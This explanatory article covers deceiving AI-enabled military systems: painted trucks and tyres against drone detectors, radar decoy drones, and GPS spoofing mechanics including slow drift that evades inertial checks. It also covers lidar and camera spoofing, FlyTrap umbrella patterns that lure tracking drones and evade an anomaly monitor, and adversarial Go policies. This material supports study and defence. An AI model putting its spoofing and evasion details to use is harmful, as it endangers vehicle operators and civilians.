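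One such case would prove only that an attack had worked once. To show that a pattern protects trucks in general, investigators would need records of all passes over patterned and plain trucks by drones running the same software, on similar roads and in similar weather, including the passes in which the pattern failed. If drones detected 80 per cent of plain trucks and 60 per cent of patterned ones, investigators would need about 80 passes over each kind to have a four-in-five chance of finding the difference. Thousands of frames from a few passes would not be a substitute, because frames from the same pass are not independent.

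Neither side is well placed to publish such evidence. The drone's owner has the recordings but would reveal a weakness by releasing them. The truck's owner can count losses but usually cannot see the output of the drone's software. Testing a captured drone outdoors against patterned trucks would remove some of this uncertainty but would not prove what happens in combat.

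## Camouflage and decoys against AI targeting in Ukraine and other recent wars

Public evidence of deception in Ukraine consists mostly of photographs, statements by officials and soldiers, and experts' opinions. These can show that someone painted a truck or built a dummy launcher, but they seldom show whether the trick worked, or whether it misled software, a person or a radar.

### Striped trucks and the Hornet

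In late May 2026, photographs on social media showed Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white patterns over their dark green paint. Newdick describes two designs, zebra stripes and swirling leaf-like shapes, which covered most of each truck, including the wheels and tyres. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, Ukraine was then sending Hornet drones and other types against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, on roads that also carry civilian traffic. A Hornet reportedly costs $6,000. Its operator can pick an object that the AI has flagged and leave the drone to finish the attack, so one person could oversee several drones.

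The paint would help most while the software is still searching and nobody has looked at the truck. Dazzle paint in 1917, by contrast, was meant to mislead an officer who could already see the ship. Stripes make a truck easier for a person to notice, and Newdick expects them to be useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, even through a camera.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that software detects 80 per cent of plain trucks but only 40 per cent of striped ones, while an operator watching the same video detects 30 per cent of plain trucks and 70 per cent of striped ones. If their misses are independent, the software and operator together detect 86 per cent of the plain trucks and 82 per cent of the striped ones. The stripes halve the software's detection rate but lower the combined rate by only four percentage points.

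A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes a strike. The paint could still work under that rule, because an operator who relies on the software's alerts will not authorize a strike on a truck the software never flagged.

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training data would certainly affect its detector. This is a case of distribution shift. Todd Humphreys agreed, though he expects any one paint scheme to work only for a short time. He said that retraining would take thousands of images of painted trucks. The Russians could then change the pattern. Both experts based their views on how such models learn, not on a test of the Hornet's software.

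Developers may not need to wait for thousands of photographs of zebra-striped trucks. Newdick notes that they can train algorithms in simulation, where they could add stripes to pictures of trucks they already have. They could even train a drone to look for the stripes. Retraining against one known pattern also carries little risk to civilians, since hardly anything else on the road looks like a zebra-striped truck.

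Teaching a model to ignore paint is harder. De Cubber warns that a model trained on military buses should not apply what it has learned to school buses. A model that treated heavy trucks of any colour as military might also flag civilian trucks. The Russians therefore gain more from changing patterns often than from finding one very good pattern.

Brave1's spokesman said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was adapting, but gave no details. Newdick drew no conclusion about how well the paint worked. Outside observers have only inferred its purpose, though their inference is plausible. The paint may also have little effect on infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths. This matters if the Hornet carries a thermal camera, as Russian reports suggest.

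### Tyres on bombers

Around August 2023, Russian ground crews began laying old tyres on the wings of bombers and strike aircraft. The tyres were probably meant to defeat seekers in missiles or long-range drones that compare a camera's view with stored pictures of an aircraft. They break up the outline of the wings and add dark circles that the stored pictures lack, so the match may be too weak for the seeker to register the aircraft as a target.

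Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported this explanation in September 2024 during a general discussion of AI models and their data. Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with tyres on its wings. This is good evidence that tyres can confuse recognition software, but Moore did not describe a Ukrainian missile that missed because of them. A missile that already has a parked bomber's coordinates might hit it without recognizing it.

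RFE/RL reports that Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A painted outline can have the right shape from directly above, but it has no height and does not warm and cool as a metal aircraft does, so a radar or thermal camera could probably distinguish it from a real one.

### Dummies for drones to find

In November 2026, *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) described mannequins in Russian trenches. The article raises the possibility that an AI system could mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it. This is plausible because a mannequin in uniform has a soldier's outline and colours, but a person watching the same video might make the same mistake. In a thermal image, though, an unheated mannequin would look much colder than a living soldier.

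Another Russian trick was clearly aimed at people. On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had found a dummy Kozerog mobile launcher at a Russian position. Oleksii Falin, the brigade's spokesman, explained that after a Russian gun fires, Ukrainian drone crews search for it. They may first find a dummy left in view, with the real weapon hidden nearby. In another case, the Russians disguised a damaged tank as the one that had fired and hid the working tank in a better shelter.

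The trick depends on the crew ending its search too early. A detector marks every object in the picture that scores above the threshold, so it would not stop early. It would still report the dummy, and it would find the real gun only if enough of it was visible.

In Falin's examples, the Ukrainians discovered the trick. A dummy that fooled them completely would appear in their records as a destroyed launcher, so published examples cannot show how often the method succeeds. If real weapons are often close to dummies, a crew that recognizes a dummy also knows where to look for the real weapons.

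Ukraine has used dummies since early in the war. After the United States supplied HIMARS rocket launchers in 2022, Ukraine set out copies to draw Russian strikes away from the real ones, according to *The Future of Deception in War*, a report for the research organisation New America (Ryan and Singer, 2025). It later added dummy artillery, air-defence radars, missile launchers and armoured vehicles. The dummies were meant to fool the whole Russian system of reconnaissance and strike, which includes drone crews, analysts and some software.

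According to Ryan and Singer, by 2025 a decoy no longer worked for either side unless it also had a heat source, occasional radio transmissions, and track marks leading to and from it. This suggests that both armies were comparing evidence from several sensors and looking for signs of activity. A model that labels single daylight pictures cannot detect radio transmissions, so some of these additions must be meant for other sensors or for people.

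Strike totals are a poor guide to how many decoys the Russians hit. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) cites about 2,800 documented strikes through mid-2024 by the Lancet, a Russian attack drone costing $30,000 to $35,000. Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 per cent. A Lancet that hits a convincing dummy howitzer would normally count as a hit, because its video ends at impact. If one hit in ten was on a dummy, the rate against real equipment would be about 70 per cent. NATO's count of decoys in Kosovo had the same weakness.

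### Gerbera and Parodiya

The best-documented decoys of the war are unarmed drones. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities and power stations with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that it also builds as the Geran. Since 2024 it has sent these decoys alongside the Shaheds, chiefly the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens that makes their radar echo resemble a Shahed's, according to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026).

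A Luneburg lens is a ball whose refractive index, a measure of how much a material slows radio waves, is highest at the centre. In an ideal lens of radius *R*, the index at distance *r* from the centre is

*n*(*r*) = √(2 − (*r*/*R*)²)

The refractive index of a Luneburg lens falls from about 1.41 at the centre to 1 at the surface, the same as air. The lens focuses an incoming radar wave on its opposite side, where a metal cap reflects the wave back through the lens in the direction it came from. A small ball can therefore produce a large echo over a wide range of angles.

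Engineers express the strength of an echo as an area, the radar cross-section. For an ideal lens with a reflecting cap, it is about

*σ* = 4π³*R*⁴ / *λ*²

where *λ* is the radar's wavelength. A lens 15 centimetres across would have a cross-section of about 4.4 square metres at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, and only 0.4 square metres at 10 centimetres. Real lenses perform less well. A Shahed's echo is unlikely to change with wavelength in the same way, so a decoy that matches it on one radar may match it poorly on another.

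Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, described the device as a 3D-printed ball wrapped in foil, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia strikes Ukraine with decoy drones* (2024). A ball of that size completely covered in foil would have a cross-section of only about 0.02 square metres. Ihnat may have been describing a lens partly covered in foil, or a cruder reflector.

The decoys mislead the radar and therefore the people who use it to assign weapons to targets. British officials quoted by The Washington Times (2024) said the decoys were meant to confuse the radar picture and tire the crews. In Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Air Force warns of threat from decoy drones*, Ihnat says that crews cannot immediately tell a Shahed from a decoy and can identify the object only later, by sound or sight. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the striped trucks because it comes from the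 side the Russians are trying to deceive, but it does not show that a recognition algorithm made the error.

Decoys seem to have made up a larger share of attacks in 2024 and 2025 than in early 2026. The British officials put the share at up to 60 per cent in November 2024. Romanenko's *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (2025) reports that Ihnat put it at half in February 2025. UNN's *Enemy increases number of decoy drones in night attacks on Ukraine* reports that only about 300 of the 728 drones Russia launched on the night of 9 July 2025 were Shaheds. For April 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) lists 6,583 launches, including 4,335 strike drones, leaving 34 per cent. An open-source analyst quoted in Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) estimated 30 to 40 per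 cent that May. These figures are not fully comparable because some cover one night and others a month, and crews never identify every drone.

Decoys also distort the defender's statistics. In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 drones and scored 886 hits, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. The success rate was 17 per cent for all drones, but 28 per cent for strike drones alone. A defender that counted every downed decoy as a success would overestimate how well it was stopping armed drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) also combines strike drones and decoys in its weekly totals of launches and interceptions.

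### What a decoy costs the defender

A decoy can be worth launching even if it never reaches a target, if the defender spends more to destroy it than the decoy cost. Maurin says Russia keeps the price of its decoys below $10,000. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the cost of a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed. Western surface-to-air missiles cost from several hundred thousand to several million dollars each, while the Sting, a Ukrainian drone that destroys other drones, costs $2,500.

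| Decoy | Interceptor | Side that spends more |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500,000 missile | Defender, 50 to 1 |
| $10,000 | $2,500 drone | Attacker, 4 to 1 |
| $2,500 | $500,000 missile | Defender, 200 to 1 |
| $2,500 | $2,500 drone | Neither |

The table assumes that every interceptor hits. If half of the interceptor drones missed, the defender would spend an average of $5,000 on each decoy. A $10,000 decoy would then cost the attacker only twice what the defender spent to shoot it down, and a $2,500 decoy would cost half as much as the defender spent. The table also leaves out the cost of radars, crews and launch sites.

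Shooting at a decoy can still be the right decision. A defender who cannot tell decoys from armed drones should fire when *p* · *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the drone is armed, *D* is the expected damage from an armed drone, and *C* is the cost of shooting it down. If 60 per cent of the drones are armed, a $500,000 missile is worth firing when *D* is above about $833,000, and a $2,500 interceptor when *D* is above about $4,200. A defender with enough cheap interceptors can afford to shoot at nearly everything, so the decoys mainly take up its time and attention.

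Ukraine had moved some way towards this by the spring of 2026. Harasym and colleagues report that its interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine shot down fell. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) describes how the Geran-4 uses speed and altitude to evade cheap interceptors. If the defender has to keep expensive missiles for the jets, a decoy that draws one of those missiles becomes valuable again.

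Crews cannot always use speed to tell a jet from a slow foam decoy, because the jets sometimes fly slowly too. Ihnat said in September 2026 that they sometimes travel at about 170 kilometres an hour, according to Ukrinform's *Ігнат*, and that Russia flies them together with ordinary Shaheds, Gerberas and other decoys. A jet is easier to shoot down at that speed.

### Sorting armed drones from decoys

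How many shots the defender wastes depends on how well it can sort the drones before firing. Let *d* be the share of decoys in an attack, *q* the share of decoys that the defender treats as real, and *r* the share of armed drones that it treats as real. The share of engagements wasted on decoys is

*dq* / (*dq* + (1 − *d*)*r*)

Suppose 100 drones arrive and 40 are decoys. If the defender treats 90 per cent of both groups as real, it engages 54 armed drones and 36 decoys, so 40 per cent of its engagements are wasted, the same as the share of decoys in the attack. Firing at fewer drones would not reduce the wasted share, because *q* and *r* would still be equal.

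| Armed drones treated as real | Decoys treated as real | Engagements | Share wasted | Armed drones ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 40% | 6 |
| 90% | 30% | 66 | 18% | 6 |
| 70% | 10% | 46 | 9% | 18 |

Better sorting, in the second row, saves 24 engagements without letting any more armed drones through. In the third row, the defender requires stronger evidence before firing, and so wastes even fewer shots but ignores three times as many armed drones. A city's defenders would probably accept many wasted shots to avoid that, which gives the attacker a reason to keep sending decoys even after the defender has learned to recognize most of them.

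Sorting decoys from attack drones also takes time. A drone flying at 170 kilometres an hour covers nearly 3 kilometres a minute, so crews who wait until they can hear or see it have less time to fire and fewer places from which an interceptor can still reach it.

Russia has made its decoys harder to deal with by arming some of them. The Washington Times reported in 2024 that some carried up to 5 kilograms of explosives. *Built as a cheap Shahed lookalike, Russia’s Gerbera now flies* (Zoria, 2026) describes a larger model, the Gerbera-2, with a 10-kilogram warhead and a separate tank of incendiary mixture. Ukrainian military intelligence says the Gerbera-2 can carry up to 25 kilograms and fly up to 1,200 kilometres, according to *HUR* (Mukhina, 2026). Militarnyi reports that other decoys carry reconnaissance equipment.

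A defender who recognizes a Gerbera can therefore no longer safely ignore it. In the second row of the table, the defender leaves 28 of the 40 decoys alone. If a quarter of the decoys carried warheads, about seven of those 28 would be armed, more than the six Shaheds the defender misses. A radar or model that correctly identifies the type of drone cannot solve this, because the armed and unarmed versions may look the same from outside.

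### A false call for help near Pokrovsk

Édouard Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. On the night of 5 January 2025, his unit did not know whether Ukraine still held a trench at Kotlyne that its men were due to occupy the next day. The unit knew the Russians were listening to its radio, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called the command centre for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and searching the trench.

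The false call was aimed at people, who seem to have reacted to it. The timing and the search fit Maurin's explanation, though a patrol could have come out by chance. This is one participant's account of one event, but it is more informative than a photograph of a dummy because Maurin's unit could watch what the Russians did next. The unit also learned from the soldiers' appearance who held the trench.

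Indian news outlets reported that during the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, the Indian Air Force flew pilotless decoys that looked like fighters on radar. Pakistani crews reportedly turned on their air-defence radars to track the decoys, which revealed the radars' positions. These accounts came from Indian defence sources, who had an interest in presenting the operation as a success, and they describe the deception of radar crews rather than recognition software.

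Maurin wants deception to target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as the enemy commander. Ryan and Singer take a more traditional view, in which the target is a human decision-maker and the enemy's sensors and analysis are only a means of reaching that person. The disagreement matters most where software acts with little human review, because a dummy can then work by drawing an attack from an autonomous drone, without changing any commander's mind.

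Maurin proposes that a decoy will either create a false picture or, if the enemy rejects it, use up analysts' attention or the automated classifier's capacity. Maurin says the effect on classifiers is a proposal, not an observed result. The claim should be treated with caution because Maurin's company would benefit if armies accepted it, but Maurin also concedes that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label a known fake.

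The claim about analysts' attention is the more convincing one. Many detectors do nearly the same amount of calculation for a video frame whether it contains one truck or ten, so extra decoys would slow the people checking the reports before they slowed the software. Maurin proposes judging a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on it than the deceiver did, and whether it gives the deceiver's forces more freedom to act. An army could measure both without access to the enemy's software, but it couldn't tell from either whether the decoy had fooled an algorithm or a person.

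## Spoofed navigation and predictable behaviour in autonomous vehicles

A vehicle that steers itself must determine its own position as well as detect what is around it. Most drones get their position from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. An enemy who falsifies that position can send a drone the wrong way even if its recognition software works correctly.

### Position from arrival times

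Each navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which it sent the signal. The receiver measures when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond, to get a distance. A false delay of one microsecond therefore adds about 300 metres to the distance from that satellite. The receiver's own clock is also slightly wrong, so the distance it measures to satellite *i* is

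*ρ*ᵢ = |*x* − *s*ᵢ| + *c* · *b*

Here *x* is the receiver's position, *s*ᵢ is the satellite's position, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the clock error. The position has three coordinates and *b* is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

A simplified case with transmitters at both ends of a straight 10-kilometre road shows how delaying a signal produces a false position. A vehicle 4 kilometres from the first transmitter measures distances of 4,000 and 6,000 metres. If an attacker delays only the first signal by one microsecond, the measurements become 4,300 and 6,000 metres, which add up to 300 metres more than the length of the road. Because a clock error affects both distances equally, the receiver corrects for the excess by subtracting 150 metres from each, which places the vehicle 4,150 metres from the first transmitter. If the attacker delays both signals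 by one microsecond, the calculated position stays the same and only the time is wrong. To make a satellite receiver calculate a chosen false position, the attacker has to give each satellite's signal its own delay.

Spoofing transmits imitation satellite signals so that a drone calculates a false position. Jamming can only leave the drone without a position, and it makes the interference obvious. An attacker can also record real signals and rebroadcast them. A receiver that accepts these signals calculates the position of the antenna that recorded them, and the extra travel time appears as a clock error. Rebroadcasting can work even with encrypted signals, because the attacker does not have to create them, but it gives the attacker less choice of false position.

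### The Texas experiments of 2012

In June 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin took over a drone's navigation at White Sands, New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The university's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) calls it the first clear demonstration that this was possible. The target was a Hornet Mini, a small helicopter drone unrelated to the Hornet that Ukraine now uses. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) report that it hovered about 18 metres above the ground, 620 metres from the team's transmitter.

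The false signals closely matched the real ones at first, so the drone's calculated position did not jump when its receiver began to follow them. The team then gradually shifted the signals, much as electronic warfare crews use a false echo to draw a radar away from an aircraft. When the false signals made the drone appear to be rising, its autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot stopped the descent about 3 metres above the ground, according to AIN's *US Investigating Spoofing* (2012).

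The drone had an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported. But its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. A false vertical speed was enough to force the drone down. A second sensor gives little protection if false data can still enter the calculation another way.

Shepard and colleagues found that they could easily make a drone crash but struggled to steer it precisely. Spoofing prevents the autopilot from tracking the drone's real movement, so the attacker has to take over the autopilot's role. To do this, the attacker must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, and predict its intended path and its reaction to each false movement.

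Iran's account of how it captured a CIA drone in December 2011 is open to doubt. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's control link, which made it fly home by GPS, and had then spoofed its position so that it landed in Iran. AIN treated the capture as an example of advanced spoofing, but Shepard and colleagues called the claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Some experts thought the method could have worked if the drone switched to civilian GPS when the military signals failed.

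### Ukraine, the Baltic and the Gulf

Ukrainian crews send false navigation signals to the drones and missiles that Russia fires at their cities. Ukraine's air force lists many Russian drones as "lost in location", meaning they disappeared without being shot down, and credits much of this to electronic warfare. In late 2024, many Shahed attack drones strayed into Belarus, as they might if following false positions. But the "lost" category also includes drones that jamming sent off course and decoys that ran out of fuel, so it does not measure how often spoofing works. The evidence for missiles is thinner. Night Watch, a Ukrainian electronic warfare group, said in 2025 that its false signals had diverted Kinzhal ballistic missiles, but the claim comes from the group that operates the system.

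Interference around the Baltic mostly affects civilians. Parsonson (2026), in *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country’s North Coast*, reported major disruption on 63 per cent of days that August. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, describes a Finnair flight that had to abandon its approach to Kuopio in Finland. It switched to another runway direction and landed on time.

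Between 21 and 23 November 2026, interference also affected the areas around Stockholm, Gotland, Helsinki and Tallinn. Drones attacked a Russian cargo ship in the Gulf of Finland the same weekend, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). A Danish naval officer suspected Russia, and an analyst whom Katola cites traced the interference over Stockholm to a ship that had switched off its tracker. Sweden's transport agency saw no sign of a natural cause but would not blame a foreign state without specific evidence.

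The largest published figures are for the Gulf. *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*, by Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data, counts the ships affected in the first days of the war with Iran. Windward's *Middle East on the Precipice* gives figures for June 2025, when Israel and Iran were also at war. JMIC, a naval information centre that advises merchant ships, published its own count (JMIC, 2026). The most recent figure is in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* (Harding, 2026).

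| Date | Source | Reported interference |
|---|---|---|
| 15–18 June 2025 | Windward | 972 ships a day on average |
| 7 March 2026 | Windward | More than 1,650 ships |
| 10–11 March 2026 | JMIC | More than 600 events in 24 hours, affecting several hundred ships and other assets |
| November 2026 | Harding | Up to 1,000 ships a day |

These counts measure different things. Windward recorded about 978,000 jamming events worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 98 per cent of them in the Gulf. That averages more than 10,000 a day in the Gulf, while JMIC counted about 600 on a day near the height of the interference. UKMTO, a British naval office that takes reports from merchant ships, said in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) that reports of interference in early August were below their March peak. But traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was then about 90 per cent below normal,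 so fewer ships were there to report it.

The totals also mix jamming with spoofing. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes ships that appeared to sail in straight lines towards the strait but were not, an effect that noise alone would not produce. JMIC advises crews to check suspicious positions against radar and landmarks, and shipping companies are retraining crews to do so, but an autonomous vehicle has to make these checks itself.

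### Protecting navigation, and deceiving the protection

One check uses the direction from which signals arrive. Real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, whereas false ones often come from a single transmitter. If two antennas are a distance *d* apart, a signal arriving at an angle *θ* from the perpendicular to the line joining them travels an extra *d* · sin *θ* to reach the farther one. This extra distance differs between satellites but is the same for all false signals from one transmitter. The receiver can then combine the antennas' outputs so that signals from the transmitter's direction cancel. Russia has fitted Shaheds with such arrays and has increased the number of antennas in them.

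An array of *n* antennas can usually cancel signals from at most *n* − 1 directions, so an enemy can respond by adding transmitters in different places. Some could be on aircraft, so that their signals arrive from above as real ones do. Cancelling signals from one direction can also block those from a real satellite close to that direction.

Cryptographic signatures let a receiver check that a signal's content came from the satellite operator. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues warned that American proposals were years from use and would verify each signal only every five minutes. Europe's Galileo system has since begun signing its civilian navigation messages. Signatures make it harder to forge a signal, but they do not prevent jamming, and a rebroadcast signal still carries a genuine signature. A receiver can also look for unusually strong signals, or for traces of the real signal beneath the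 false one. But a careful spoofer's signal is only slightly stronger than the real one, and reflections from buildings can leave similar traces.

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Its sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up these measurements to track the vehicle's movement, so small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of about ½*at*² after time *t*. An error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the estimated position off by 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten.

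A drone can compare its inertial position with its satellite position and reject the satellite position when the two differ too much. But the check must allow for ordinary sensor error. If an attacker shifts the false position with an acceleration of only 0.001 metres per second squared, the difference is no larger than sensor error could explain, and after ten minutes the drone could be 180 metres off course. Many systems also use satellite positions to correct the inertial sensors, so a slow attack can corrupt the inertial position too. Sound can directly disturb the small gyroscopes in drones, though *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the attacks that work only at short range.

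Matching camera images to a stored map corrects inertial drift without any radio signal. It works poorly over open water, in fog, or when snow or shelling has changed the ground. An enemy can also disrupt the match with smoke or by covering distinctive landmarks. The tyres on Russian bombers were probably meant to spoil a match with stored pictures in a similar way. Making a drone accept a wrong position is harder than making the match fail, because the enemy would have to imitate a whole stretch of landscape. But where fields or streets look alike, a false satellite position could lead the software to search the wrong part of the map and accept the best match there.

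A combination of these methods is therefore much harder to deceive than any one of them, provided that one false input cannot corrupt the rest. An attacker may still succeed by making the methods disagree, because a drone that turns back whenever its position is in doubt will not complete its mission.

### False lidar and camera inputs

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. If a reflection returns after time *t*, the object is at distance *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. If an attacker sends a suitable pulse that arrives 0.1 microseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar will record a point 15 metres away where nothing exists. Enough such points can look like an obstacle. Strong light can also blind the sensor, which is the optical equivalent of jamming.

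Some drones use two cameras to avoid collisions, calculating distance from the difference between the two views. An attacker can project light into the lenses to create a false difference, making the drone detect an obstacle that isn't there. Xie and colleagues use a range of 6 metres for such an attack on a drone. Aiming at a small, moving sensor from much farther away would be difficult, so these attacks are more plausible near a defended gate or vehicle than across a battlefield. They are also useful only if the attacker can predict how the drone will respond to the false obstacle.

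### When an enemy can foresee the response

If an enemy can predict how a system will respond to a given input, the enemy can choose an input that produces a useful response. The Texas team exploited a simple case, in which an autopilot holding a fixed height descends when its data indicate that it is rising.

FlyTrap exploits the way a camera drone follows a person. The tracking software draws a box around the person in each frame. The person's height in the frame is proportional to *H*/*d*, where *H* is their actual height and *d* is their distance from the camera, so the drone keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone moves closer. Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, computed patterns and printed them on umbrellas, which made the software draw the box around a small part of the umbrella.

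If the pattern reduces the box to a fraction *k* of its proper height, the drone approaches until it is at *k* times its original distance. When *k* is one half, a drone that started at 12 metres stops at 6. The researchers also designed patterns with progressively smaller shapes inside them. As the drone gets closer and its camera resolves more detail, the box shrinks further and the drone keeps approaching.

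The researchers first tested drone tracking models that they knew completely. For safety, they carried the drone by hand towards the umbrella until the box returned to its original size. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, from all seven starting distances, but these ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some were already within range. The 0.5-metre results are more informative, because only the two progressive patterns brought the drone that close, and they did so every time.

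The team then flew three commercial drones without access to their software, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Within 9 metres in 60% of flights, within 6 metres in 30%, no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Crashed in 80% |

In a separate demonstration, the researchers captured the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun. Its controller screen showed the tracking box locking on to a small part of the umbrella, which is good evidence that the pattern caused the approach. The success rates are uncertain after ten flights, since six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. Only the umbrella whose pattern resembled a standing person worked on the commercial drones.

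A plain photograph of a person on the umbrella might therefore achieve part of the effect. In digital tests against known models, photographs scored 36 per cent on the researchers' measure of success and the computed progressive patterns scored 54 per cent. With a new person in a new place, the scores fell to 13 and 34 per cent, so the patterns had a slightly larger advantage when the attacker could not prepare for the exact scene.

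Software that checks whether a tracked object behaves consistently did not reliably detect the attack. One check raised an alarm in 61 per cent of cases against the original patterns, but in only 3 per cent after the researchers adapted them to evade it. Another raised more alarms about an ordinary umbrella than about the adapted patterns.

FlyTrap is a greater threat to drones that watch people from a distance than to strike drones, which are meant to get close. DJI told Military.com, in *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, that its products are not for military use. Military trackers may use other sensors or rules, but any drone that judges distance only by apparent size would have the same weakness. A captured drone might also reveal other rules that its owner wants to keep secret.

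### Exploitable habits in superhuman Go programs

A more capable system may still behave in predictable ways that an enemy can exploit. The best evidence comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, lost 97 per cent of its games to an attacking program that loses to human amateurs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and using that copy's network to predict its replies.

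The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring KataGo has formed. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how KataGo misses repeated chances to save the ring. Searching longer does not reliably help. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack can succeed even when KataGo searches 10 million positions before a move. One of the researchers learned to play the attack by hand and beat several other superhuman programs.

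KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training data, and the new version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it. They also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of network.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
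|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with added examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with more examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 positions per move, so all the versions here played well above human level. The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games after the nine rounds won only 4 per cent when the program searched 4,096 positions. But training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on the program it beat.

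The programs learned to resist particular attacks without learning the general idea, which a novice can grasp in a few minutes. Most of the new attacks still surrounded a ring of stones. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, pointed out that such positions vary so much that it matters little which variant an attacker finds. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself is unlikely to explore strategies that neither would use. Drone software trained only in simulated battles against itself could have the same weakness.

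The comparison with war is limited because a Go attacker can play any number of games against an unchanging copy, while an enemy without a captured drone gets few attempts and poor information about why each one failed. But finding the predictable behaviour is the hard part, and once someone has found it, others may be able to exploit it with little equipment.

### A game with two routes

Game theorists measure this weakness as *exploitability*, the gap between how well a strategy does against its most damaging opponent and the best result that any strategy can guarantee. Suppose a supply drone can take a northern or a southern route each night, and the enemy can guard only one. If the drone always flies north, an enemy who has noticed will always meet it. If it chooses between the routes at random with equal probability, the enemy will meet it half the time, whichever route it guards.

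If the drone flies north with probability *p*, an enemy who knows *p* meets it with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. This probability is lowest, at one half, when *p* = 0.5. A drone that flies north 70 per cent of the time is met on 70 per cent of nights, so its exploitability is 20 percentage points, the excess over that minimum. If the drone strictly alternates, an enemy who spots the pattern meets it every night, even though its behaviour looks varied.

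Choosing between the two routes with equal probability is not always best, because one may be more dangerous. For example, a drone that meets the guard might be lost 90 per cent of the time on the northern route, which crosses open ground, but 30 per cent of the time on the southern route, where trees provide cover.

| Drone's choice | Chance of loss if the enemy guards the north | Chance of loss if the enemy guards the south |
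|---|---|---|
| Always south | 0% | 30% |
| Half and half | 45% | 15% |
| North one night in four | 22.5% | 22.5% |

Using the more dangerous route one night in four gives the lowest guaranteed risk. A planner who ruled out that route would face a 30 per cent loss rate once the enemy noticed. In March 2026, JMIC similarly advised merchant ships in the Gulf to avoid predictable patterns of movement.

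### What the commander needs to foresee

Commanders need to foresee what a drone will do so that they can keep it away from their own troops and aircraft, predict where it might harm civilians, and rely on it to arrive when they need it. Varied behaviour also makes a drone harder to test. A drone that makes ten independent choices between two actions can behave in 1,024 different ways, and a test of its usual behaviour would cover only one of them.

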